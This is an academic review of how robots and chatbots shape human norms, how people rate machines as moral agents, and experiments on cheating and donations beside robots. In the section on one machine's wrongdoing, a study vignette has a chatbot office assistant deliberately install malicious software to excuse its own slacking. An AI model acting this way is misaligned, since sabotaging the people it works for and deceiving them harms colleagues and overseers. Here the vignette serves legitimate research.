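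*Obstacles and defaults* usually shape conduct without working through beliefs about norms. If the museum parks the robot across the quick way out, visitors have to walk past the donation box, and more of them may give because giving has become easier. The museum's booking chatbot might also add a two-pound donation to every order unless the customer objects. A customer who overlooks the charge donates without thinking about it. Another might take the two pounds as a hint about what people normally pay, in which case the default does work through a norm belief.

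A robot that juggles by a museum's exit can change donations through *distraction or arousal*. Some visitors may be too absorbed to remember the donation box, while others may give more because the show put them in a good mood. These effects don't depend on any belief about norms, so they are mere modulation, even though giving to a museum is generous.

If the robot has a camera and a link to the guards, it may also deter thieves by making them afraid of being caught. A thief knows that stealing is against the rules, but he uses this knowledge only to predict what the guards will do. He would be just as careful about a rule he thought ridiculous. Fear of a penalty is therefore only modulation, while fear of what other visitors would think is normative influence, because it depends on what they approve of. The two are often mixed, and Bicchieri's definition of a social norm allows for both.

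*Norm activation* by definition works through a norm, but it does not change any belief about that norm. Suppose a manager is using a chatbot to polish a reference for an employee he wants to get rid of. The chatbot asks whether everything in the letter is accurate, and he deletes the sentence about her punctuality. He already believed that references should be honest, but had avoided thinking about it.

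*Informational influence* has to be divided according to what the information is about. If a chatbot tells a traveller that the bridge is closed and she takes the ferry, no norm is involved. If it tells her that people in Japan don't tip, and she puts her purse away, it has influenced her through a belief about what others do and expect. Suppose Marta learns from the chatbot that her father's medicine causes drowsiness, and this settles whether she reports him. The medical fact affects her choice only because she thinks it wrong to endanger strangers, so this also counts as normative influence. Ultrasound can work in the same way. *Designing a good life* (2012) distinguishes reasons about what is the case, what can be done and what should be done. These examples show how a machine that supplies only facts can change someone's view of what should be done.

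*Approval-driven conformity* works through a norm even when the question isn't a moral one. For example, a visitor taking part in a quiz with three robots in front of an audience might repeat their wrong answer, though he knows better, because he doesn't want to seem awkward. It would be worth finding out whose approval he wanted, since he may be worried about the audience's opinion and not the robots'.

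*Advice with reasons* works through a norm when the reasons are moral ones. Marta's chatbot told her that her father could kill someone, and this changed her view of what a daughter may do. "Take the bus, because parking is expensive" also gives a reason, but the reason is financial, not moral. We would have to see how other people respond to the same advice with a bad reason or none to know whether the reason persuaded Marta, and not just the chatbot's confident tone. A person can also keep using a good reason after the conversation ends. If Marta later applies this one to an uncle who drives after drinking, without asking a chatbot, she has *internalised* the view, meaning that she holds it as her own beyond the situation that produced it.

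*Praise and rebuke* normally work through norms, because they express approval and disapproval. A visitor may donate again after the robot thanks her for her kindness, and a tourist may learn from a scolding that he isn't supposed to touch the statues. But praise can also work simply as a reward, like a biscuit given to a dog. If a cheerful jingle brought back as many donors as the robot's thanks, there would be little reason to think the approval mattered.

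### The robot that only watches

A silent robot is harder to classify if it has eyes and seems to watch people. Suppose visitors give more when it faces the donation box. Perhaps it reminds them of what they already think they owe, which is norm activation. They may instead worry about their reputation, because somebody might see the robot's recordings. Or the robot may just unsettle them, and they drop in a coin without quite knowing why. Concern for reputation counts as normative influence, since it depends on what others approve of, but unease on its own is mere modulation.

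Takings alone cannot separate these explanations. They do, however, make different predictions about what would happen if the museum repeated the comparison under other conditions:

| Condition | If the robot activates a norm | If visitors worry about their reputation | If the robot only unsettles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find out who gave | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
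| Visitors see no reason to give, but know that others approve of it | No effect | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| An equally unsettling machine without eyes takes the robot's place | Effect weakens | Effect weakens | Effect remains |

To make giving anonymous, the museum could switch off the robot's camera in front of the visitors and have everyone drop a sealed envelope into the box, with or without money in it. It would also have to ask visitors what they think about giving, preferably weeks earlier, because the question could activate the norm.

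The results would probably be messier than the table. People may feel watched by a pair of eyes they know are plastic, so they might still worry about their reputation when nobody could identify them. A visitor may also feel uneasy because he thinks he ought to give. Researchers have tested whether people are more honest or generous near a silent robot, but a change in behaviour alone would fit all three explanations.

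### Passive and active influence

Jackson and Williams contrast social robots with driverless cars, partly because a robot that speaks can put a norm into words. They think social robots can exert normative influence "purposefully and actively", whereas driverless cars would affect other drivers' norms passively and unintentionally.

The word "purposefully" need not imply moral agency, because the purpose may belong to the people who built or installed the robot. If the museum programs its robot to say that most visitors give, the robot has a purpose only in the sense that a speed bump has one, and Brey would call it an intentional moral factor. A more sophisticated robot might have the goal of filling the box and choose whichever sentence was most likely to achieve it. Its influence would then be harder to foresee, but pursuing a goal would not make it a moral agent, since a chess computer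 does that too. To be a moral agent on the demanding account, the robot would have to speak because it recognised a moral reason to do so, and its success with visitors could not show that it did.

A manufacturer that wanted to calm traffic could program its cars to keep a long following distance, and might deliberately change driving norms without the cars saying anything. Talking robots can also influence norms by accident. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams study questions that robots ask automatically to clarify a command, before their software has checked whether the command is wrong. The important difference between the robot and the car is therefore that the robot can communicate a norm, whether or not anyone intends it to.

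### Social agents

Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, adopt Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency and the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction. They leave out intentions and goals because people who use a robot can't observe them. They define a *social agent* as an agent capable of social action, and a social action as one that threatens or affirms the *face* of the person it addresses.

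Face is a term from politeness theory for the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. *Negative face* is a person's claim to act freely and not be imposed upon, and *positive face* is the desire that others approve of one's self-image and wants. If the museum's robot asks a visitor for money, it threatens his negative face, and if it calls him stingy, it threatens his positive face. Jackson and Williams cite a formula by Brown and Levinson, who developed the theory, for the weight *W* of such a threat:

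*W* = *D*(*S*, *H*) + *P*(*H*, *S*) + *R*

Here *D* is the social distance between the speaker *S* and the hearer *H*, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the degree of imposition, which depends on the culture and the situation. A request for fifty pounds from an unfamiliar robot therefore weighs more than a request for a coin from one the visitor greets every week. Jackson and Williams accept that nobody can measure these quantities precisely.

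They think that almost all communication affects face. Even a robot that only informs its human teammates about their surroundings imposes on them slightly, by implying that they ought to act on the information. On this theory, advice, praise and rebuke are all social actions. But a social action doesn't always influence norms, since an insult can hurt someone without changing their conduct or their view of what is right.

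Whether a robot is a social agent also depends on the level of abstraction. Jackson and Williams discuss SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks while a remote human operator chose its lines from prepared scripts. It was a social agent to the people who ordered snacks but not to its developers. Jackson and Williams suggest using "perceived" moral or social agency for agency at the user's level, and "actual" agency for agency at the developer's level. This is risky for moral agency because it treats a user's impression of a robot as a kind of moral agency, when the impression may only reflect something about the user.

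Jackson and Williams also argue that moral and social agency can occur separately. They use "moral agent" in Floridi and Sanders's weak sense, for any agent that can do good or harm. Their example of an *asocial moral agent* is a driverless car. People expect it to make moral decisions, such as whether to hit a school bus or kill its own passenger, but it hardly communicates. It signals before turning, but it would do so even on an empty road, so Jackson and Williams think the signal has little or no effect on anyone's face. Their example of an *amoral social agent* is Kismet, an expressive robot from MIT. It can affirm a visitor's face by looking happy when she comes in, or threaten it by looking disgusted, but it can do almost nothing else.

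The car is the more convincing example. Kismet is amoral only if communication alone can't do real good or harm, and that seems wrong. A lonely man might be worse off if the robot looked disgusted every time he came into the room. The same reasoning would make a text-only chatbot amoral, since it can't act outside a conversation either. Yet a few sentences from one were enough to make Marta's father lose his licence.

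## Ratings: when people see machines as moral agents

A museum could use an exit questionnaire to find out whether visitors see its robot as a moral agent. Psychologists and communication researchers use similar methods to study perceived moral agency, which matters in practice because people who blame a robot may excuse its manufacturer.

### Asking directly

In 2019, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published a questionnaire that measures how far people attribute agency or morality to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". Her definition appears in HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction research.

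The scale has ten items in two subscales. The *Morality* items cover both reasoned and intuitive morality. The *Dependency* items describe a machine that relies on its programming or on human control, so agreeing with them means seeing less agency. The two subscales roughly match Himma's two requirements for moral agency, which are knowledge of right and wrong and the free choice of one's acts. It is useful to score them separately because a visitor may think that the museum's robot has excellent morals and also that it only does what its programmers told it to do, and a single total would hide this.

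Banks's scale meets 11 of the database's 13 guidelines. She tested statistically which items belong together, checked that grouping again, and reported both reliability (whether related items get consistent answers) and validity (whether scores relate to other measures as they should). The scale misses two because she had fewer than ten respondents for each item in the initial set and did not report how strongly every item was tied to its group. This is a respectable record for a questionnaire. Banks claimed only that the scale measures an attitude, and the record gives researchers reason to think it does.

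### Blame and other indirect signs

Few researchers have used the scale so far, so Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, also look at indirect signs that people see a machine as a moral agent, such as blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes two early experiments of this kind. In one, people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than they blamed a machine-like one. In the other, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the task.

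However, blame is an unreliable sign that people see a machine as a moral agent. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) cite an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. They also cite one by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a person or a company when a risky decision ended in harm. Stuart and Kneer think people looking for a culprit prefer a human one. Neither result is good evidence of whether the participants thought the machine understood what it was doing.

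People might blame a machine more when they see it as less of a moral agent. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants generally attributed less moral agency to an AI driver than to a human one. The paper suggests that this could make them condemn the AI more, because they assume it can only do what it was programmed to do. Participants also attributed more moral agency to drivers who sacrificed a few people to save many than to drivers who followed a moral rule, and the driver's choice affected the ratings more than whether the driver was human. Participants may have thought that weighing lives takes more reasoning, or they may simply have approved of the choice.

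Other evidence also suggests that the ratings partly reflect approval. Manoli and colleagues asked people how likely an assistant was to do various good and bad things, and to rate it on Banks's scale. People who expected good conduct from a chatbot gave it higher scores (a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match), and those who expected bad conduct gave it lower ones (−0.56). The correlations for a human assistant were almost the same. But an embezzler is as much a moral agent as an honest bookkeeper, since otherwise nobody could blame him for embezzling. If visitors gave the museum's robot high scores on the scale, they might only have meant that it seemed nice.

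Different measures can also give different results within a single experiment. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants gave an AI lower morality ratings than a human who faced the same dilemma (53.1 against 61.7), but their judgments of whether the choice was permissible or wrong did not differ between the two. The difference in morality ratings was small. Its partial eta squared was 0.024, which means that the type of agent explained 2.4% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain. Banks likewise concludes in *Good Robots, Bad Robots* that people may judge an act the same way whoever performs it, while the kind of agent and its physical presence affect whom they hold responsible.

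### What goes with higher ratings

Tok and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and report that human-like behaviour in a machine promotes perceived moral agency or may be a precursor to it. The machine's appearance and presentation may also matter, and so may the age of the person judging it. Culture and setting shape the perception too, especially in military and other high-stakes situations. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* points to cues that a chatbot can give without a body, such as expressing emotion, offering personal opinions and sounding confident. Tok and colleagues find that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. Much of their evidence is indirect, so some of these factors may affect blame more than they affect perceived moral agency.

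Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of existing systems in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They surveyed 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a plate, a cat and a corporation. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two answers.

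The plate scored 9 and an adult human 94. Among the AI systems, the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 23, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest, at 55, which was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's score. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. The corporation scored well above every AI system.

Participants also rated each thing's mental *agency* (its ability to plan and control itself) and its *experience* (its ability to feel pleasure and pain). Among the AI systems, higher ratings of each went with higher ratings of moral agency. If a participant rated one system ten points higher than another on mental agency and the same on experience, the model predicts a moral agency rating 2.8 points higher. For a ten-point difference in experience, with mental agency the same, it predicts 2.6 points. In a further analysis of all 26 things, experience had almost no relationship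 with moral agency among the non-AI things once mental agency was taken into account. Perhaps people share some of Himma's intuition that there is little point in blaming a machine that can't feel anything, although a survey like this can't show that perceiving feelings causes people to see a moral agent.

Together, the two ratings explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiating game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for mental agency, but for moral agency it scored above only the Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the car scored so highly because it can kill people. That seems likely, since one of the questions was about harming a person. Ladak and colleagues also admit that two questions cannot fully separate people's views of the machine from their views of its owners and makers,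 though a further analysis suggested that this did not explain the results.

### When one machine does wrong

Manoli and colleagues studied whether one machine's misconduct changes what people think of other machines. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues can't work properly, and many are told off for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant installs ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various good and bad things, and how likely such assistants in general were to do them.

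The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal, a name that sounds neither very human nor very robotic. This time, participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call the ratings for bad acts "negative moral agency".

| Group rated for bad acts | After the ordinary act | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
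| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. This difference was significant but modest (partial eta squared = 0.04). Manoli and colleagues call it a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but know that humans vary.

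"Double standard" is a harsh name for this result, because even after the sabotage, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general than from humans in general. They had also known people all their lives and could learn little about them from one more story about a bad colleague, whereas many had little experience of AI. It may be reasonable, then, that they changed their minds more about AIs.

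The results for the individual assistants don't show a consistent bias against machines either. In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, the sabotage raised average expectations of bad conduct by 1.90 points for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human, although they write that the rise was larger for the chatbot. In the second experiment, the rises were almost equal.

Participants also read in the story that the chatbot had acted intentionally and wanted an excuse, so they did not have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of their recruits for failing to identify whether the assistant was a human or an AI, which suggests that a chatbot described as slacking and scheming was hard to recognise as a machine. The experiments show that people generalise from one AI's apparent wrongdoing to other AIs. They are weaker evidence that people would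 have seen a wrongdoer rather than a fault if the same software had simply appeared on the company's computers.

### When the programmers come into view

People may not think of a robot's programmers unless someone mentions them. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested what difference mentioning them makes. They told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill the four miners aboard unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill another miner. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the decision belonged to a repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves, who had to decide how to program it.

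| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants' judgements of the repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning the engineers significantly reduced approval of the robot diverting the train, by 9.2 percentage points on the first question and 10.4 on the second. Approval was significantly lower for the programmed robot than for the repairman on the first question but not on the second. The main finding is therefore that participants judged the robot differently depending on how it was described. It is less clear that people hold programmed robots to a stricter standard than humans.

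Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People might accept a terrible choice in an emergency but dislike turning it into a standing rule, or they might object to leaving such a choice to a machine at all. Chen and Xie asked participants to explain their answers and used a language model to sort the replies by theme. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of replies about the plain robot and 12.4% of replies about the robot whose programmers were mentioned. This fits the second explanation, though Chen and Xie treat the analysis as tentative.

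The robot and the deaths were the same in both versions, so a difference in the robot's abilities cannot explain the drop in approval. The museum might see a similar drop if it put a sign beside its robot naming the firm that wrote its software.

### How people treat machines

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined experiments in which people dealt one-to-one with either a machine or a human. They included only studies in which the two partners behaved and performed alike. Of 162 eligible studies, 146 had usable figures. Zhou and colleagues report each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value here means that the machine received less of whatever was measured than the human did.

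| Response to the partner | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Prosocial behaviour towards the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement with the partner | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |

Prosocial behaviour included sharing money in the dictator game, and moral engagement included feeling guilty. In situations that called for trust, people relied on machines about as much as on humans (*g* = −0.02). People seem able to depend on a machine without feeling that they owe it much.

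The results for agency varied widely between studies. The gap was large when people met their partner face to face, but smaller and not significant when they communicated through a computer. The gap in responsibility was medium to large in online studies where people imagined the encounter, and not significant in laboratory studies where the encounter was real. That should make us cautious about the experiments by Manoli and colleagues and by Chen and Xie, whose participants only read stories. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, so their figures provide little evidence about how people deal with more recent chatbots.

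How people treat a machine is a separate outcome from how it changes their treatment of others. A museum visitor might donate ten pounds because a robot spoke to him, then kick the robot on his way out. In the dictator game, he might give the robot nothing because it has no use for money. To study how the robot affects generosity to the museum, researchers have to measure donations. In their review of the moral psychology of machines, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff draw a related distinction between machines as moral agents, whose decisions affect people, and machines as moral patients, which are affected by people's decisions.

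Psychologists also use "agency" to mean a person's own *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's body and events in the world, which leads people to feel responsible for what they cause. When Marta sent her report to the licensing authority, she may have felt that she was doing it herself, or that the chatbot had more or less done it for her. She could have felt either way whatever she thought of the chatbot's morals. Zhou and colleagues found practically no difference in people's sense of agency between machine and human partners (*g* = 0.01, from nine studies), although people attributed much less agency to the machines. A researcher who mistook the first result for a measure of attributed agency would wrongly conclude that people see machines and humans as equally capable of acting.

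### What a rating can establish

Ratings are good evidence of what people attribute to machines, at least under the conditions of the study. Researchers can also use random assignment to find out what changes these attributions, as Chen and Xie did by mentioning the engineers. This matters to courts that have to explain to a jury who built a self-driving car, and to companies that want the jury to blame the car instead of them.

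Ratings can't establish that a machine recognises moral reasons, because raters usually have no way to check. Ladak's participants saw a picture and two sentences, and many of them were unfamiliar with several of the systems. A low rating also doesn't show that a machine lacks the capacity. If a future robot could act on moral reasons, people might still give it a low rating because it looked like an ordinary machine.

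Someone who thinks that moral agency is conferred can object to this. If being a moral agent depends on how a community treats something, as being a club's treasurer does, then people's attitudes help to make it one, and there is no hidden fact for them to get wrong. But a club's members have to do more than rate someone highly in a survey to make her treasurer. They have to appoint her, give her the accounts and be able to remove her if money goes missing. Fenoglio likewise requires more than popular opinion for moral agency.

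Participants in Ladak's survey rated a corporation far above any AI system. The corporation's description mentioned that it can own assets and incur liabilities, and courts do hold companies liable. Companies had this legal standing before the survey, so the ratings did not create it.

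## Experiments with silent robots: honesty and giving

People may rate a robot low as a moral agent and still behave better when it is in the room. Researchers have tested this by letting people cheat, take food or keep money near a robot that gives no moral message. Some of these robots spoke to give instructions or comment on a game. One robot was an exception and told people not to cheat, but its results help to explain those of the quieter robots.

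### The robot in the photograph

In 2007 Terence Burnham and Brian Hare published an experiment with a picture of Kismet, the expressive robot from MIT. Participants played a *public goods game* in groups of four. In each of six rounds, every player received ten tokens, which they could keep or put into a group account. The experimenters doubled the tokens in the account and divided them equally among the four players. Each token contributed therefore earned the group two tokens but returned only half a token to its giver. Each player did best by keeping everything, although all four would have doubled their money if everyone had given everything. Nobody knew which of the other people in the room were in their group.

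Half of the players saw a picture of Kismet facing them on their computer screens, and they gave 29% more than the others. The magazine Reason reported that the sample was 96 students from Harvard Business School. Burnham and Hare suspected that people involuntarily detect eyes, even a machine's, and use this to judge how private a situation is. However, the other players saw no robot, so Kismet may simply have amused people or made them more alert. A picture of an equally odd machine without eyes would have been a better comparison.

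Psychologists had already reported similar effects without robots. People gave more in a dictator game when their computer displayed a pair of eyes, and they paid more into the honesty box of a shared coffee room when a picture of eyes hung above it.

Later work weakened the case that eyes make people generous. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reported two meta-analyses, which found no effect on how much people gave or on whether they gave at all. Sparks and Barclay had reported in 2013 that people became more generous if they saw eyes briefly, but not if they saw them for longer. Both later worked with Rotella and Mishra on *No Effect of "Watching Eyes"* (2021), a failed replication.

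Defenders of the effect reply that it depends on the circumstances and the kind of behaviour. In a supermarket, images of eyes affected donations more strongly when the shop was quiet, perhaps because a busy shop already has real onlookers. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do "Watching Eyes" Influence Antisocial Behavior?*, expected eyes to have a more reliable effect on people tempted to do something bad. They pooled 15 experiments and found that images of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%.

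Both sides may be right, since one addresses generosity and the other misconduct. Burnham and Hare measured generosity, where the pooled evidence is against an effect, so their 29% increase is not a reliable guide to what a museum's donation box would collect. This literature gives somewhat better support to experiments on cheating beside a robot, though a robot that turns its head to look at someone is quite different from a photograph.

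### Cheating and stealing beside a robot

Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, built a robotic head with a tablet face that displayed two eyes. They randomly assigned 60 people in Pittsburgh to work alone, beside the robot, or beside a human experimenter. A square with dots on both halves appeared on a laptop for 1.25 seconds, and participants had to say which half had more dots. In two-thirds of the rounds, they earned ten cents for choosing one side and one cent for choosing the other, regardless of which was correct, even though the instructions were to be as accurate as possible.

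The robot glanced around the room and occasionally looked at the participant. The experimenter did the same, following prompts on a tablet, and neither could see the participant's screen. The robot spoke only at the end, to thank participants and send them to report their earnings.

Hoffman and colleagues measured dishonesty with a cheating index:

*CI* = *P*(errors towards the better-paid side) − *P*(errors towards the worse-paid side)

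Honest mistakes should fall about equally on both sides and cancel out, so a higher index suggests more cheating. In the rounds that tempted people to cheat, the index averaged 0.286 for those who were alone, 0.201 for those with the experimenter and 0.199 for those with the robot.

The robot therefore did as well as the human, but the evidence that either made a difference is weak. The main analysis found no difference in accuracy between the three conditions. Hoffman and colleagues then combined the two groups with company and compared them with the people who were alone. The gap, calculated from their test statistic, was about 0.46 standard deviations. They reported *p* = 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10.

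Their questionnaire offers a hint about how the robot might have worked. Participants felt less guilty after the task if they had been with the robot (1.50 on a seven-point scale) than with the experimenter (2.42), although they had cheated just as much. They also thought the robot had looked at them 46% of the time and the experimenter 27%, although both had followed the same pattern. Perhaps people felt that the robot was watching them but did not much mind what it thought. However, the guilt result was also borderline, and people who feel little guilt may still care about approval.

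A year later, members of the same team ran an experiment outside the laboratory. In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016) put a tray of sweets marked "Reserved" on a table in a university's student area. In three sessions nobody guarded it, in three a person sat beside it, and in three a robot stood there, swaying slightly and looking in random directions. A hidden camera recorded who took something. The table shows how many of the people who looked at the tray took something.

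| Session | Nobody there | Person there | Robot there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 28 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 61 |
| Second | 3 of 20 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 56 |
| Third | 3 of 58 | 1 of 38 | 13 of 102 |
| All | 9 of 106 (8%) | 2 of 95 (2%) | 15 of 219 (7%) |

Forlizzi and colleagues conclude that the robot did not prevent dishonesty, whereas the person almost eliminated it. They ran no statistical tests because so few people took anything. The robot's poor record also depends on a single session, which had 13 thefts. In the other two robot sessions, 2 of the 117 people who looked took a sweet, compared with 6 of 48 when nobody was there. Passers-by sometimes took a sweet after seeing someone else take one, so one student may have prompted several of the 13 thefts.

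The robot attracted attention. Of those who came within two metres of the table, 72% looked at the tray when the robot was there and 34% when nobody was. Of everyone who came that close, 5.0% took food beside the robot, compared with 2.9% at the unguarded table. The robot was meant to protect the sweets, but it may have led more people to take them by drawing attention to the tray.

People's remarks near the table suggest that they were assessing the robot's abilities. One student told a friend, "It's not listening. It's a robot, we could take a cookie." Another had a friend turn the robot around first. Forlizzi and colleagues distinguish between obeying a rule for fear of the consequences and obeying it out of a commitment that other people's judgement can support. They think the robot made people feel watched but not judged. The person at the table read or studied and avoided eye contact,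 so being looked at can hardly explain why that person was so effective. But a person can also shout "put that back", and passers-by may have had that in mind. Nobody interviewed them, so we don't know whether they feared disapproval or a scene.

### A robot that notices

Sofia Petisca and her colleagues studied what a robot has to do to discourage cheating. In *Cheating with robots* (Petisca, Esteves and Paiva, 2019), they asked 72 people at a Portuguese university to throw a virtual die 20 times. Before each throw, participants silently guessed whether the higher number would be on the top or the bottom. They reported their guess only after seeing the result, so nobody could prove that they had lied. A score of 75 points earned five euros.

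Some participants were alone. Others sat beside a robotic head that followed them with its gaze and said nothing. For the rest, the same head also gave the instructions, announced when ten throws were left, and read out the score. Honest guessing should succeed about half the time.

| Condition | People | Average success | Test against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 21 | 59% | *p* = 0.003 |
| Silent robot | 26 | 53% | *p* = 0.192 |
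| Robot that gave instructions | 25 | 58% | *p* = 0.026 |

Petisca and colleagues conclude that the silent robot inhibited cheating and the talking one did not. They suggest that speech exposed the robot's limitations and put people at ease, while the silent robot kept them guessing about what it could do. The experiment does not establish that the two robots affected cheating differently, though the explanation is appealing. A direct comparison of the three conditions found no significant difference (*p* = 0.355), and the conditions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in success. Failing to detect cheating beside the silent robot does not show that people cheated less there.

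The 50% benchmark is also unreliable. Everyone saw the same fixed sequence of throws, in which the higher number was on top only 8 times out of 20. An honest person would have scored 40% by always guessing "top" and 60% by always guessing "bottom". Petisca and her colleagues used random throws in their later experiments. The two robots also sat in different places, and only the silent one could see the participant's screen.

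Petisca's doctoral thesis, *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (2020), reports an experiment in which the silent robot appeared only on video. She recruited 160 Americans online to play the die game at home, half of them with a looped video of the robot gazing out and blinking. Both groups cheated, with no significant difference between them. Burnham and Hare's picture of Kismet had an effect, but on giving rather than honesty, and their participants were in a laboratory with other people in the room. Petisca suggests that a video may be too weak, or that people at home worry less about their reputation. The second explanation would fit a normative route, but the experiment cannot separate the two because nobody played at home with a physical robot.

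She then had a robot respond to suspicious scores. At a Swedish university, 123 people played 48 throws, either alone or beside Pepper, a humanoid robot, which spoke after the 12th, 24th and 36th throws. In one condition, it made remarks such as "This is a fun game" whatever the player did. In the other, it usually commented on the player's progress, but if the player had scored at least 52 points in the last 12 throws, it said something like "That is an unusual amount of luck". An honest player would score that high only about 5% of the time. To win a second cinema ticket, players needed 210 points in total, an average of just over 52 for every 12 throws.

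The table shows the percentage of successful guesses that players reported, adjusted for gender.

| Throws | Alone | Unaware robot | Aware robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 72 | 69 | 67 |
| 13–24 | 71 | 68 | 66 |
| 25–36 | 74 | 65 | 60 |
| 37–48 | 75 | 71 | 57 |

People cheated in all three conditions, and the overall difference between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060), but the pattern of cheating over time did differ significantly (*p* = 0.036, partial eta squared = 0.04). In the last 12 throws, people beside the aware robot cheated less than people beside the unaware one, by 0.53 standard deviations, though Petisca chose to test this difference after seeing the pattern. The experiment, later published in a journal as *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca, Leite and colleagues, 2022), is the best evidence in the series that a robot can reduce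 cheating, because the decline came after the robot had shown that it was following the game.

Petisca concludes that a robot should either conceal the limits of its abilities or show that it can catch a cheat. If so, the robot's influence depends largely on whether people think it can detect cheating, which suggests deterrence, a form of mere modulation. Other parts of the thesis fit this reading. When Petisca asked 164 people about imaginary cases, they considered it wrong to be dishonest towards a robot but expected to feel little guilt, and often gave the robot's lack of abilities as a reason people would do it. In another experiment, with 65 people, an aware robot that had first played a cooperative game with them and talked about "we" reduced cheating no more than one that said "you". If people had wanted the robot's approval, making it friendlier might have reduced cheating further.

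Petisca doubts that participants feared punishment, because the consent form ruled out recordings. She thinks instead that the robot's comments may have made it harder for people to cheat and still see themselves as honest, or may have made them worry about how others saw them. The first could be norm activation, and the second would also be a normative route. She could not choose between them, partly because her measure of public self-awareness was unreliable.

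The aware robot also gave a moral message, since one of its lines was "Do not be a cheater". A robot that only announced "You have guessed 11 of the last 12 correctly" would show the same awareness without the moral language. If it worked just as well, the explicit accusation probably did not matter, although some people might still take the number as an accusation.

### Pupils and height

Two studies from 2025 varied what a robot looks like. In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) had people play a coin-toss game that tempts players to cheat. Their partner was a human, a machine-like robot or a humanoid avatar on a screen. Each type of partner had either large or small pupils, and the humans wore special contact lenses. The participants were 200 Europeans (97 in a laboratory and 103 from the general public) and 75 people in Japan.

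The Europeans were more honest with the human than with the artificial partners. This gap seemed to widen when the pupils were large and tended to close when they were small. The Japanese participants seemed about equally dishonest with all three partners, apart from a slight difference between the human and the avatar when the pupils were small. Diana and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no effect sizes, so the contrast between cultures may not replicate.

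Their European results differ from those of Hoffman and colleagues, who had found a robot about as effective as a person. But Hoffman's robot was a bystander, while the one in the coin-toss game was the partner, and people may cheat a robot yet treat others honestly in its presence. Diana and colleagues also didn't test people playing alone, so they can't tell whether an artificial partner made anyone more honest.

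Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, studied compliance instead of honesty. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credit. A robotic service table then rolled in, carrying a tablet that invited them to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The table was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm for the others.

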